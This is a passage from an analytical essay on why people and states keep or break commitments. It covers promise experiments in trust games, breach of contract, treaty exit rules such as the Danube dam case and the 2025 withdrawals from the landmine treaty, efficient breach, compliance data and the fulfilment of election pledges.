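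We will call the two players the investor and the manager. If the investor stays out, each gets $5. If she goes in, the manager can keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or he can roll a die. If he rolls, he gets $10 whatever the result, and she gets $12 unless the die shows a one, in which case she gets nothing. An investor who ends up with nothing therefore can't tell whether the manager kept the $14 or rolled a one.

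A manager who cares only about money will never roll, and an investor who foresees this will stay out. But when nobody could send messages, 20 of 45 managers (44%) chose to roll. In other sessions, each manager could first write whatever he liked to his investor, and 28 of 42 (67%) then chose to roll. The share of pairs in which the investor went in and the manager rolled rose from 20% to 50%. Messages from investors to managers made no significant difference. When Charness and Dufwenberg raised the payment for staying out to $7, messages from managers again increased the share of managers who chose to roll, from 25% to 49%.

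Across both versions, 79% of the managers who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who sent some other message or none. The effect of promising is probably smaller than that gap, because the managers chose what to write, and those who already meant to roll had good reason to say so. Ismayilov and Potters found a similar gap in their own trust game, but average cooperation didn't fall when they barred promises from the messages. Some of the gap may therefore exist because trustworthy people are more willing to promise.

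The students may also have wanted to look good to the experimenters. Other researchers repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure to remove that motive, and their results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. People also keep promises outside the laboratory. *Promises on the go* reports two field experiments with 406 German students near a university cafeteria. In one, 63% kept a promise to pay back at least half of €4 they had received, though they faced no penalty for breaking it. Only 22% of a control group paid back that much when deciding whether to return money without having promised. In the other experiment, 54% kept a promise to stamp and post a card. When the experimenters left out the word "promise", 52% posted it, so the agreement seems to matter rather than the word used for it.

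The sums in these experiments are small. *Most people keep their word rather than their money* reports that varying the stakes had a negligible effect, which is reassuring, but research budgets limit the stakes anyone can test, and no participant risked losing a farm or an election. When other people guessed how many would keep their promises, their estimates were too low by up to 40%. This bears on reason (c), that others are not keeping comparable commitments. A promisor who breaks her word because she *expects* others to break theirs may be acting on a fear that is usually exaggerated, at least where little is at stake.

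### Disappointing people or breaking one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explained their results by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than they expect. If the manager keeps the $14, the investor loses the $10 that rolling would have brought her on average. His guilt is therefore 10 × *g* × *b*, where *g* is his sensitivity to guilt and *b* is his estimate of the probability she gave to his rolling. Rolling costs him $4, so he rolls if 10*gb* is more than 4. Suppose *g* is 0.5. If he thinks she gave him a 60% chance of rolling, his guilt is worth $3 and he keeps the money. If his promise has raised that to 90%, his guilt is worth $4.50 and he rolls.

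The students' guesses fit this model. In the $5 version with messages from managers, those who rolled guessed the investors' confidence at 73% on average, compared with 45% among those who didn't. But the decision may have shaped the guess, since someone who has decided to roll may assume that other people expect it. The rival explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects.

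People who rely on a promise have reason to care why promisors keep their word. Promisors who mainly want to avoid disappointing people can make a breach more comfortable for themselves by lowering expectations first, for example by sounding pessimistic in interviews. This won't help them much if they care about keeping their word for its own sake.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, designed an experiment to separate the two. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchange short messages in pairs, and 79% of the messages contained a promise to roll. He then randomly picked one student in each pair to decide whether to roll, with the same payoffs as before but in euros. In half the pairs, he replaced the other student with someone from a different pair. The decider knew about the switch and could read the messages the new partner's previous partner had written. The new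 partner didn't know about it, so their expectations stayed the same.

If deciders only want to avoid disappointing people, someone else's promise should move them as much as their own. It didn't. The percentages who rolled were:

| | Same partner | New partner, who had received a promise from someone else | New partner, who had received no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decider had promised to roll** | 73% | 54% | 52% |
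| **Decider had not promised** | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Deciders who had made a promise were much more likely to roll for the person they had promised than for a stranger with similar expectations. They also knew that new partners who had received a promise expected more than those who hadn't, but they treated the two groups almost identically. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake. His statistical tests used only six independent sessions, but the pattern also held when he analysed individual decisions.

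The result is also what most philosophers of promising would expect, because a promise creates a duty to a particular person. On both Scanlon's and Owens's views, Marta owes the tomato grower nothing on account of what another neighbour told him. But the result leaves open whether Marta cares about expectations she herself created, because Vanberg's switch also changed who had made the promise.

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, therefore kept the pairs together and varied the recipients' expectations at random. Their 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a similar game in which the promisor might be unable to pay. After she had sent her message and the recipient had agreed to play, both learned whether her chance of being able to pay was 5/6 or 1/6. A recipient who trusted her completely would expect $10 on average in the first case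 and $2 in the second. Only the promisor then learned whether she could pay. If she could, she chose how much of $12 to give.

Promisors who could pay gave an average of $7.08 when the recipient had good reason to expect the money and $6.48 when he didn't. They had made the same promise in both cases, so expectations do seem to matter. But even for a fully trusting recipient, an $8 fall in what he could expect lowered the payment by only 60 cents. Students who had made no promise showed no significant difference, and Ederer and Stremitzer suggested that people feel guilty about disappointing expectations mainly when their own promise supports those expectations. This suggestion is less certain, because students chose whether to promise, and the effect after a promise was not significantly larger than the effect after other chat.

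Each student also decided for both the likely and the unlikely case, which may have hinted that the answers should differ. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, avoided this by giving different people different written scenarios. Expectations again mattered more when a promise had created them, though participants only imagined what they would do. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, treat both Vanberg's result and Ederer and Stremitzer's as causal evidence, and the two results are compatible. People most likely dislike both breaking their word and letting down someone who relied on it. If so, lowering expectations before a breach would remove some of the discomfort but leave much of it.

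Smart could accept these results. He expected that he would keep his own desert island promise out of habit, and these experiments detect a habit of keeping promises. Ross, who treated people's considered convictions as the evidence for moral theory, would find the results more encouraging, but a student who gives up €4 hasn't shown that she was obliged to. She also isn't much like a government or a company, where the people who have to keep a promise are often not the people who made it. Vanberg's deciders cared little about promises that someone else had made.

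### When the contract names a price

A student who broke her promise in these games faced no penalty, but a seller who breaks a contract usually owes damages. According to the theory of efficient breach, she has done nothing objectionable if she pays them in full. Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron (2009), in *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract*, used web questionnaires to find out whether ordinary people agree. Participants read about breaches of contract and answered questions about the law, the money and the morality.

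In one study, participants were more punitive towards someone who deliberately broke a contract than towards someone who carelessly caused an accident, even though the victims lost the same amount. Wilkinson-Ryan (2010) reviews similar research in *Fault in Contracts* and reports that many people consider breach a moral harm whatever the victim lost. This view is closer to Owens's idea of a bare wronging than to Thomson's and Hurd's focus on losses.

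People seem to act on this view too. In Wilkinson-Ryan's *Incentives to Breach*, participants made a deal with an anonymous partner and then received increasing offers of money to break it. They generally wanted a substantial premium to do so, whereas the theory of efficient breach predicts that any profit would be enough.

In *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach* (2010), Wilkinson-Ryan found that people were more willing to break a contract for profit if it included "liquidated damages", a sum the parties agree in advance that whoever breaks the contract will pay. The law provides for damages even when the contract doesn't mention them, so the availability of damages alone doesn't explain the difference. She argues that writing the sum into the contract makes clear what each side can expect, so breaking the contract no longer violates their shared understanding.

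If that is right, Shiffrin and her critics are each right about different contracts. People seem to read a contract as Markovits and Schwartz do if it sets out both options, and otherwise as Shiffrin does.

However, people may still think it wrong to break an agreement that states the consequence of doing so. A mortgage tells the borrower that she can lose the house if she stops paying, yet *Do Liquidated Damages Clauses Affect Strategic Mortgage Default Morality?* (Seiler, 2016) cites surveys in which 80% to 90% of the public thought it immoral to stop paying while still able to afford it. Borrowers and lenders presumably see repossession as what happens when the deal goes wrong, rather than as an acceptable way to complete it.

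This is a reason for anyone drafting a commitment to include exits and say plainly that using them is allowed. Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron found that the damages people set before a breach are less punitive than those they set after one, so a promisor will probably get better terms by negotiating at the start than by asking for understanding later. If the text doesn't mention exits, Wilkinson-Ryan's review suggests that people often apply ordinary moral norms, which are strict about promises.

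The drawback of a clause that lets people pay instead of keeping a promise is that they will keep it less often. If Marta could pay to water her lawn, her neighbours would resent the sprinkler less, but she would probably run it more often. Unless the price covered the harm, the neighbours would be better off with a plain promise that she would feel guilty about breaking. The experiments also concern contracts about money, and a clause may excuse a breach less when the promisee never wanted payment.

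### Leaders who back down

The motive for a breach affects how people judge it. *Breach Is For Suckers* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, 2010) argues that victims are angry because they feel exploited, and tests this with questionnaires that separately vary betrayal, unequal outcomes and intention. People who felt exploited were inclined to retaliate even when doing so left them worse off. The theory also explains why people think it worse to break a contract to make an extra profit than to avoid a loss.

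This distinction resembles the one between reason (a), the temptation that a commitment was meant to resist, and reason (b), facts that nobody foresaw, but the two don't match exactly. A seller who receives a higher offer faces an ordinary temptation. A seller whose costs have doubled may face something nobody foresaw, or a risk that the buyer was paying her to take. People may forgive her in both cases, although she has reason (b) only in the first.

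Political scientists have tested new information more directly in research on audience costs, the domestic political penalty for a leader who threatens another country and then backs down. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, embedded experiments in public opinion surveys. Some respondents read about an American president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others about one who threatened to send troops and then didn't. The country stays out of the conflict in both stories, so any difference in approval must come from the broken threat. Respondents disapproved more of the president who had made the threat, under a wide range of conditions, and the penalty grew as the threats escalated.

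Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz built on this in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). Respondents punished the president less in versions of the story where he explained that he had backed down because of new information. Bearce and Cook (2015) describe the overall experimental evidence on audience costs as "somewhat mixed", but this result is what one would expect from the distinction between (a) and (b), since people object less to a leader who has learned something than to one who seems to have lost his nerve.

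The respondents, however, were reacting to what the president said he had learned. They couldn't inspect the intelligence, and voters usually can't either, so a leader who has merely lost his nerve can give the same explanation and get the same milder reaction. If citing new facts reliably softens the reaction, promisors have even more reason to present (a) as (b). An explanation therefore deserves much more weight when someone independent can check it.

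A threat is also an odd test of promise-keeping, because the threatened country would gladly release the president from it. Gauthier came to think that a rational person has no reason to carry out a threat that has failed. The penalty for backing down may reflect voters' dislike of inconsistency, or worry about their country's reputation, more than a belief that the president owes it to anyone to go to war. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz didn't compare this penalty with the cost of going to war. Going to war could lose a president more approval than backing down would.

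Trade agreements are closer to ordinary promises, because the other country wants the promisor to comply. *Promises or Policies* (Chaudoin 2012) reports a survey experiment on whether people care more about a leader's consistency or about the policy itself. Respondents who already had a view on trade, for or against, reacted little when told that their leader had broken an agreement. Only those with no opinion on trade were noticeably bothered. Public anger may therefore protect a commitment least when people care most about the policy it covers. But when voters forgive a leader for raising a tariff they wanted, that doesn't release him from the agreement, because he made it with another country.

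## Treaty exit rules and the record of compliance

International law has rules on when a country may stop keeping an agreement with another. Most of them are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. For states, the Convention answers some of the questions about changed circumstances that divided people in Sidgwick's day.

### The rules for leaving

Article 26 states the basic principle that a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Helfer (2005) explains in *Exiting Treaties* that a state should normally negotiate with its partners instead of acting alone when it finds a treaty too burdensome.

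Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty if all the other parties consent, which amounts to release by the promisees, or as the treaty itself allows. Most modern treaties allow withdrawal, usually after notice. The notice is typically a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives no reasons. Arms control treaties more often require reasons, but they let the departing state judge them. Under the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile systems, either superpower could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States left in 2002.

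Under Article 56, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. It must also give a year's notice. Helfer lists four major human rights agreements without an exit clause, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under the prevailing interpretation, the states that joined them can't withdraw.

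Two other articles apply whether or not a treaty has an exit clause. Article 60 deals with a "material" breach by another party, which is reason (c) in the list of why calculations change. Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969) defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty has only two parties, the victim may end or suspend it. If there are more, the others can end it by unanimous agreement, and a state that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any party may also suspend its own performance if one state's breach radically changes everyone's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and Marta's well is quite similar, since each household's restraint is worth much less once another starts watering.

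Article 60 makes an exception for rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people. If one army tortures its prisoners, the other still may not torture its own, because those prisoners did not break the treaty.

Article 62 covers reason (b), facts that nobody foresaw. A state can use a change of circumstances to end a treaty only if:

1. the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent;
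2. the parties did not foresee the change;
3. the change radically transforms what the state still has to do.

A state also can't invoke Article 62 to undo a boundary, or to escape a treaty when its own breach caused the change. The article is therefore much narrower than the vague excuse Ross had warned about, because it depends on how the change affected the bargain. A change that merely makes a treaty more burdensome to keep will rarely meet the third condition.

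No article covers reason (a). A state can't leave a treaty just because it now faces the temptation it promised to resist, unless the exit clause lets it leave without giving a reason.

### Hungary's dam on the Danube

The leading case on these rules is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both then communist, agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in Slovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. The project was supposed to generate electricity, help shipping and prevent floods. During the 1980s many Hungarians came to fear that it would damage wetlands and groundwater, including the wells that supply Budapest.

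In February 1989 Hungary signed a protocol to speed up the project. In May it suspended work at Nagymaros, and in October it abandoned the site. Czechoslovakia, which had nearly finished its own part, began preparing an alternative called Variant C that could be built entirely on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary announced that it was ending the treaty, and in October Czechoslovakia diverted the river. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up.

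Hungary relied on Article 62, among other arguments. The article is a rule of customary law as well, as Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* notes, so it covered a treaty that the two countries had signed before either joined the Vienna Convention. Hungary pointed to several changes, and the court rejected each of them:

- **Politics.** The project had been part of the economic integration of the communist bloc, which no longer existed. The court answered that the treaty was about energy, shipping and floods, and that the political system was not an essential basis for agreeing to it.
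- **Economics.** The project had become less profitable in a market economy. The court accepted that this might be true but did not think it radically transformed Hungary's obligations.
- **The environment.** Scientists knew more about the dangers, and environmental law had developed. The court held that the parties had not been wholly unable to foresee this, because the treaty had articles on water quality and nature protection that allowed them to take new knowledge into account.

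Parties that write a flexible treaty show that they expected change, which makes it harder for them to claim later that a change was unforeseen. This result is defensible because a state that can adjust a treaty has less need to end it, but that holds only if its partner is willing to adjust.

Hungary also argued that it had acted out of necessity. The court agreed that protecting the environment could be an essential interest, but it found the dangers too uncertain and distant to justify stopping work and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with them. It also noted that Hungary had helped bring about the situation.

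Hungary could not rely on Czechoslovakia's breach to end the treaty, partly because of timing. The court held that Czechoslovakia was entitled to prepare Variant C but not to put it into operation, which it did in October 1992. Hungary had given notice of termination in May, before any material breach had occurred. The court added that Hungary's own earlier breach had led Czechoslovakia to act as it did. It also rejected the argument that a treaty lapses once both sides have broken it, because it thought accepting this would set a disturbing precedent. This approach may seem strict, but it stops a state from provoking a breach and then using it as an excuse to leave.

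Although the treaty survived, the court did not order Hungary to build the dam at Nagymaros. By then both countries had given up the plan to release water in surges at times of peak demand, which was the main reason for a second dam, so the court saw no point in building it. It told them to negotiate how to achieve the treaty's aims and held that each owed the other compensation. Riedener and Schwind would probably approve, since the part of the promise that had lost its point no longer had to be performed, while the rest still bound both sides. The negotiations went badly, and Slovakia returned to the court in 1998.

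Helfer quotes another lawyer's observation that no state had ever won a court case by arguing that circumstances had changed. He argues that states rarely need to, because an exit clause lets them leave without proving anything. This is plausible for most treaties, but Hungary lost even though its treaty had no exit clause, which is when Article 62 should matter most.

### Landmines on Russia's border

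The Ottawa Convention has an exit clause, so Finland and its neighbours could leave without relying on Article 62. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. None was in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ended, so all five withdrawals took effect, the last in February 2026. All five states can now lawfully make, store and lay anti-personnel mines.

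The military argument for leaving the landmine treaty is that mines slow an invader down, which matters to countries with small armies and long borders. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, where its minefields did much to stop the Ukrainian offensive of 2023.

By itself, Russia's absence from the treaty is a poor excuse for leaving. Finland stayed out for more than a decade, largely because of its border with Russia, and joined in 2012 knowing that Russia had not. Under Hobbes's test, a fact that did not prevent the promise can't excuse breaking it. Finland can reasonably argue that the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was new evidence of what Russia was prepared to do, though Russia had already invaded Georgia in 2008. That argument would probably not satisfy Article 62, because the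 treaty's drafters clearly foresaw war when they included a rule on leaving during one. The exit clause therefore allowed these states to leave when they most likely could not have done so under the general law.

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines opposed the withdrawals. They argue that mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child and keep killing for decades after a war. The campaign's yearly survey, *Landmine Monitor*, counted more than 6,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2024, the great majority of them civilians. A 1996 Red Cross study, endorsed by a group of military officers, concluded that the weapons' limited military value did not justify this harm. The fighting in Ukraine makes the claim of limited military value harder to defend, but it does not weaken the claim about harm to civilians.

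Not every neighbour of Russia responded to the threat by leaving the treaty. Norway stayed, and its government argued that abandoning the ban would weaken the stigma against the weapon. Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and mostly remote, so its decision to stay doesn't prove that Finland was wrong to leave.

Ukraine's position is legally much weaker. Under the Ottawa Convention, a state at war cannot leave until the war ends, and this rule already applied when Ukraine might first have wanted to leave. Ukraine accepted an American offer of anti-personnel mines in late 2024, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention. The convention gives no basis for that suspension, and Article 57 of the Vienna Convention, as its heading in FCDO (1980) indicates, allows suspension only under a treaty's own terms or with the consent of the parties.

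The general rules don't help Ukraine much either. It can't use Article 60 against Russia, because Russia isn't a party and so can't breach the treaty, and the exception for humanitarian rules might rule this out anyway. Article 62 allows suspension as well as termination, and Ukraine could argue that the treaty's drafters imagined a war, but not an invasion on this scale by a neighbour that lays mines freely. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because the Danube judgment required a change that the parties had not foreseen.

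Ukraine's moral case is stronger than its legal one, since it might lose territory and lives by keeping its promise. But when Ukraine ratified the treaty in 2005, it accepted the clause against leaving during a war.

About 160 states remain in the treaty. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a study of withdrawals between 1815 and 2014, provides some evidence on whether a few departures can cause the rest to collapse. One member's departure generally made no difference to an organisation's survival, but the risk of collapse rose with the share of members leaving. The five departing states are only about 3% of the treaty's members, but they are among the members with the most to gain from mines, so other threatened states may learn more from their departure than that percentage suggests.

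### Efficient breach of treaties

Finland left lawfully, and Ukraine claims to have acted lawfully. Posner and Sykes (2011), in *Efficient Breach of International Law*, argue that states should sometimes go further and openly break a treaty. They apply the theory of efficient breach from contract law. In their view, international law has no moral force of its own, so a state has reason to comply only if complying does some good.

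Their argument for breaking a treaty instead of leaving it depends on the size of modern agreements. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) cover thousands of goods and services. If an economic or political shock makes one obligation very burdensome, a state that leaves would give up all the others too. Renegotiating would require the agreement of more than 150 members, any of which could hold out for a favour. It may be better for the state to break the one obligation and accept a penalty equal to the harm it causes. A higher penalty would deter useful breaches, and a lower one would encourage harmful ones. If others notice a type of breach only a third of the time, the penalty should be three times as large.

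Posner and Sykes's main example is Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones. WTO judges ruled against the ban, but Europe kept it, and in 1999 arbitrators allowed the United States to block about $117 million of European trade a year. Posner and Sykes think European governments may well have gained more from keeping the ban than American and Canadian governments lost. The retaliation let Europe keep a popular policy in exchange for lost trade, without wrecking the trade system.

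The main opposing view is Joost Pauwelyn's. In his 2008 book *Optimal Protection of International Law*, he argues that a state should normally need another state's consent before taking away something a treaty entitles that other state to. This is close to Shiffrin's objection to efficient breach in contracts, since it leaves the decision with the promisee. The UN International Law Commission also holds, in its articles on state responsibility, that a state that breaks an obligation must still perform it, so paying for the damage doesn't entitle it to continue the breach.

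Posner and Sykes reply that consent is realistic when two countries have a narrow treaty but not when 150 have a broad one. The beef dispute doesn't fit this reply well. It had only three main parties, and by 2009 they were settling it by agreement, with Europe keeping its ban and letting in more hormone-free beef. Two decades of breach and retaliation may have made the agreement possible, but the other side's consent ended the dispute.

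Retaliation is a poor measure of the harm a breach causes. When the United States retaliates with a tariff on French cheese, American cattle farmers receive nothing, and American shoppers pay more. WTO rules also don't allow retaliation for the harm a state does while the case is going on. Brewster (2013), in *Posner and Sykes Book Symposium*, points out that a court with limited remedies can create more opportunities for cheating than a system in which each state decides how to respond. When Posner and Sykes call a breach of trade law efficient, they are counting gains and losses to governments, which may care more about an industry that lobbies them than about the public.

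Efficient breach makes most sense for tariffs and similar obligations, where another state bears the loss, can roughly measure it and can retaliate. It makes little sense for landmine bans, because the people hurt would mostly be civilians, often in the country that lays the mines, and no other government could collect compensation on their behalf.

A state that breaks or leaves a treaty may also lose some of its partners' trust. Posner and Sykes doubt that this matters much for an open democracy, because other governments can read its laws and listen to its politicians instead of relying on its past conduct. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* offers evidence that it can matter. Using a dataset of treaties registered with the United Nations, he argues that after a state lawfully withdraws from a treaty, the remaining members ratify fewer agreements with it.

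### What the compliance figures can show

If some breaches are efficient, perfect compliance would not be the ideal. Hafner-Burton and Victor (2013), in *Posner and Sykes Book Symposium*, note the implication that holding states to every obligation might undermine cooperation. How often states do what they promised is still useful to know.

States seldom leave multilateral treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost any members. Older treaties had lost members more often, and 14% of those concluded in the first five years after the war had lost at least one. Still, from 1975 a state left some treaty about once every ten days, so withdrawal is more common than many lawyers had assumed.

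The count of treaty withdrawals combines very different acts. Some governments were formally leaving obsolete agreements, and others left an old treaty to join its replacement. The records rarely include a motive. They also omit threats to leave, which can win concessions without anyone leaving, and they can't include states that stayed in a treaty and quietly broke it.

In the early 1990s Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally comply with treaties, and that when they don't, the cause is more often confusion or lack of capacity than a decision to cheat. On this view, help and discussion work better than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom countered in "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996) that compliance is high because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway.

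A treaty's "depth" is the size of the change it requires. A treaty that requires a state to cut pollution by 2% has no depth if the state already planned to make that cut, and the state will comply without enforcement. If the treaty requires a 30% cut, the state has much more to gain by cheating, so a larger penalty is needed to prevent it. The fact that states comply with shallow treaties without punishment therefore doesn't show that they would do the same with deep ones.

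Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein disagreed about a commitment that members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can make. Members that accept Article VIII of the IMF's charter agree not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions without the Fund's approval. Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions. They were also more likely to comply when other countries in their region did, as one would expect if states treat reason (c) as an excuse.

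Von Stein replied in 2005 that the commitment mostly screens states instead of constraining them. The IMF encouraged governments to accept Article VIII once they had removed their restrictions and looked able to manage without them, so those that accepted were already likely to comply. When she used a statistical model that allowed for hidden differences between states that had accepted and states that hadn't, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered the same year by comparing states that had accepted with otherwise similar states that hadn't, and still found an effect.

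Neither method settles the question. Matching similar states controls only for differences that researchers can observe, and a government's private intention to keep its markets open isn't one of them. Von Stein's model allows for such intentions, but its results depend on assumptions about how they are distributed.

A hypothetical example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that 60 of 100 states would refrain from using some weapon anyway, and that 50 of them join a treaty banning it. Of the 40 states that want the weapon, ten join, and the treaty leads five of those to give it up. Then 55 of the 60 members (92%) refrain, compared with ten of the 40 non-members (25%). The treaty seems to have raised compliance by 67 percentage points, but it changed the behaviour of only five states, or 8% of its members, because the other 50 compliant members would have refrained without it.

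In a 2022 paper in *PNAS*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined 224 studies of treaties' effects. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters, security and the sea mostly didn't. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice they found that might make the less successful kinds of treaty more effective.

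This fits Downs and his colleagues' argument, but it may also partly reflect selection. States choose whether to accept enforcement, and they may accept it more readily where they already expect to comply. Trade partners can also punish each other by raising tariffs, whereas a government that mistreats its own citizens usually does no direct harm to other states. Adding a court to a human rights treaty would not by itself give those states a reason to use it.

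Selection also affects the landmine treaty's record. Russia, China and the United States did not join, so the treaty's compliance rate before 2022 never included the armies that most wanted to keep their mines. The treaty still had an effect. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining, which it would hardly have done without the treaty, and a treaty can also influence states that never join.

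Even with a perfect correction for which states join, compliance rates would not measure how often states keep a treaty when breaking it appears beneficial, because they also count the occasions when a state had no reason to break it. Suppose a treaty requires something of a state 100 times, and on 95 of them the state has no reason to refuse. If it complies those 95 times and breaks the treaty the other five, its compliance rate is 95%, even though it never complied when breaking the treaty looked better. To measure a commitment's effect in such cases, researchers would need to know when governments seriously considered breaking a treaty and decided not to, and governments seldom publish that.

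## Election and party pledges, kept and broken

Parties publish their promises before an election, and anyone can check afterwards whether they kept them, so researchers can count kept and broken pledges. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) did this for more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in the United States, Canada and ten European countries.

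The researchers counted a statement as a pledge if it committed the party to a specific action or outcome that could be tested later. A promise to treat everyone fairly didn't count, however firmly the party made it, because nobody could show that it had been broken. A statement that the party "supports" a particular tax cut did count, so the figures include some statements that Grotius would have called intentions.

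Researchers then checked laws, decrees and budgets and scored each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled. Scoring pledges is much more reliable than identifying them. In their 2016 manuscript, which covers a slightly smaller set of 18,743 pledges, Thomson and colleagues report that when nine researchers separately marked the pledges in part of a Canadian manifesto, any two of them agreed on about 74% of the pledges. When seven researchers scored the same 40 pledges, any two agreed 93% of the time.

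Parties that entered government fulfilled 59% of their pledges at least partially (5,044 of 8,547). The rate was 86% in the United Kingdom, where all five governments studied, from 1974 to 1997, were single-party majorities. Swedish parties that governed alone without a majority fulfilled 87%, and a Swedish majority coalition fulfilled 68%. Austria, Bulgaria, Ireland and Italy had the lowest rates.

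Sharing power with another party made the biggest difference. Other things being equal, the odds that a party in a majority coalition fulfilled a pledge were about a third of the odds for a party governing alone with a majority. If the party governing alone had an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1), the party in the coalition would have about a 58% chance. Within coalitions, a pledge was more likely to be fulfilled if the party held the prime ministership or if a partner had promised something similar, but controlling the relevant ministry made no clear difference. Economic growth and a longer time in office also helped, while parties that had never governed before were less likely to fulfil their pledges. University of Limerick's *New study on the fulfilment of election pledges* describes more recent research on over 800 pledges by the parties in Ireland's 2020–2024 government, which found that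 a large budget surplus had let them fulfil far more than they otherwise could have.

These rates have the same weakness as the compliance rates for treaties, since they include many pledges that nobody was tempted to break. Parties fulfilled 89% of their promises to leave something as it was, which often requires no action. In Germany, 45% of the pledges made by parties that lost were at least partially fulfilled, partly because the winners had promised the same things. The rates also don't separate parties that chose to break a pledge from parties that couldn't keep it. A party whose coalition partner blocks its tax cut has broken a pledge by this measure, even if it never changed its mind.

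### What voters believe and what they punish

Most people underestimate how well politicians keep their promises. In 31 of 33 countries in an international survey that Thomson and colleagues cite, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises. In *Party Mandates and Democracy*, a book from the same project, Naurin, Royed and Thomson (2019) contrast this belief with their finding that parties mostly do not break their promises. The two can be partly reconciled. Someone who wanted a pledge fulfilled in full may see a "partially fulfilled" one as broken, and a count that treats every pledge equally won't show whether a party broke the one that people cared about. People are also much more accurate when asked about a specific promise, and can often say correctly whether a party kept it.

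Matthieß (2020, *Retrospective pledge voting*) tested whether voters act on this knowledge, using data from 69 elections in 14 countries. Governing parties usually lose votes at the next election, and in her data the average loss was about five percentage points. Her model predicts that a party that kept half its pledges would lose about seven points, while one that kept 80% would lose about two. She expected the effect to be stronger where voters could easily tell who was responsible, such as under single-party government, but found no evidence of this.

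Each additional percentage point of pledges kept goes with about 0.15 points of vote share. A party with 100 pledges that broke one more would therefore lose about 0.15 points if all pledges mattered equally, which is a fairly small incentive to keep any particular promise. A famous pledge surely matters more and an obscure one less. The relationship is also a correlation. Matthieß accounted for unemployment and inflation, but a united and competent government might both keep more pledges and be more popular for other reasons.

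Her later book, *Retrospective Pledge Voting and Political Accountability* (Matthieß, 2024), addresses this with two other kinds of evidence. In surveys from 17 elections, parents, pensioners and students were less likely to vote for a governing party that had broken promises to their own group. In an experiment about an invented German party, people who learned that it had broken a pledge on education spending were less willing to support it. An experiment with real parties and pledges gave weaker results in the same direction. People who already distrusted politicians reacted more strongly, so an opponent who publicises a single broken pledge may reduce a party's support most among them.

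The book also finds that junior coalition partners tend to lose votes however many pledges they keep. The German liberal party FDP, which the book uses as an example, promised tax cuts in 2009, won nearly 15% of the vote and joined a coalition as the smaller partner. It delivered no general tax cut, lost ten percentage points in the 2013 election and dropped out of parliament. Broken pledges probably contributed, but the party would probably have lost votes anyway.

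### The Liberal Democrats and tuition fees

Britain's Liberal Democrats had a similar experience. Before the 2010 general election, the National Union of Students asked candidates to sign a pledge to vote against any increase in university tuition fees in the next parliament. The Liberal Democrat leader, Nick Clegg, and hundreds of his party's candidates signed it. The party's manifesto went further and promised to phase out fees over six years.

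No party won a majority, and the Liberal Democrats formed a coalition with the larger Conservative Party. In December 2010 the government asked Parliament to raise the maximum fee from about £3,300 a year to £9,000. Of the 57 Liberal Democrat MPs, 28 voted for the increase, 21 voted against it and the rest abstained or were absent.

One of the two reasons party leaders gave was that the public finances were worse than they had realised, which is reason (b), facts that nobody foresaw. This is hard to accept, because the government had published its forecast of an enormous deficit before the election. A review of fees was also under way and due to report after polling day. Everyone expected it to recommend an increase, which was why the students wanted signatures. Breaking the pledge was therefore a case of (a), the temptation that the commitment was meant to guard against. According to documents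 leaked to the *Guardian*, a small group of senior Liberal Democrats had concluded two months before the election that the party should not fight for its fees policy in coalition talks.

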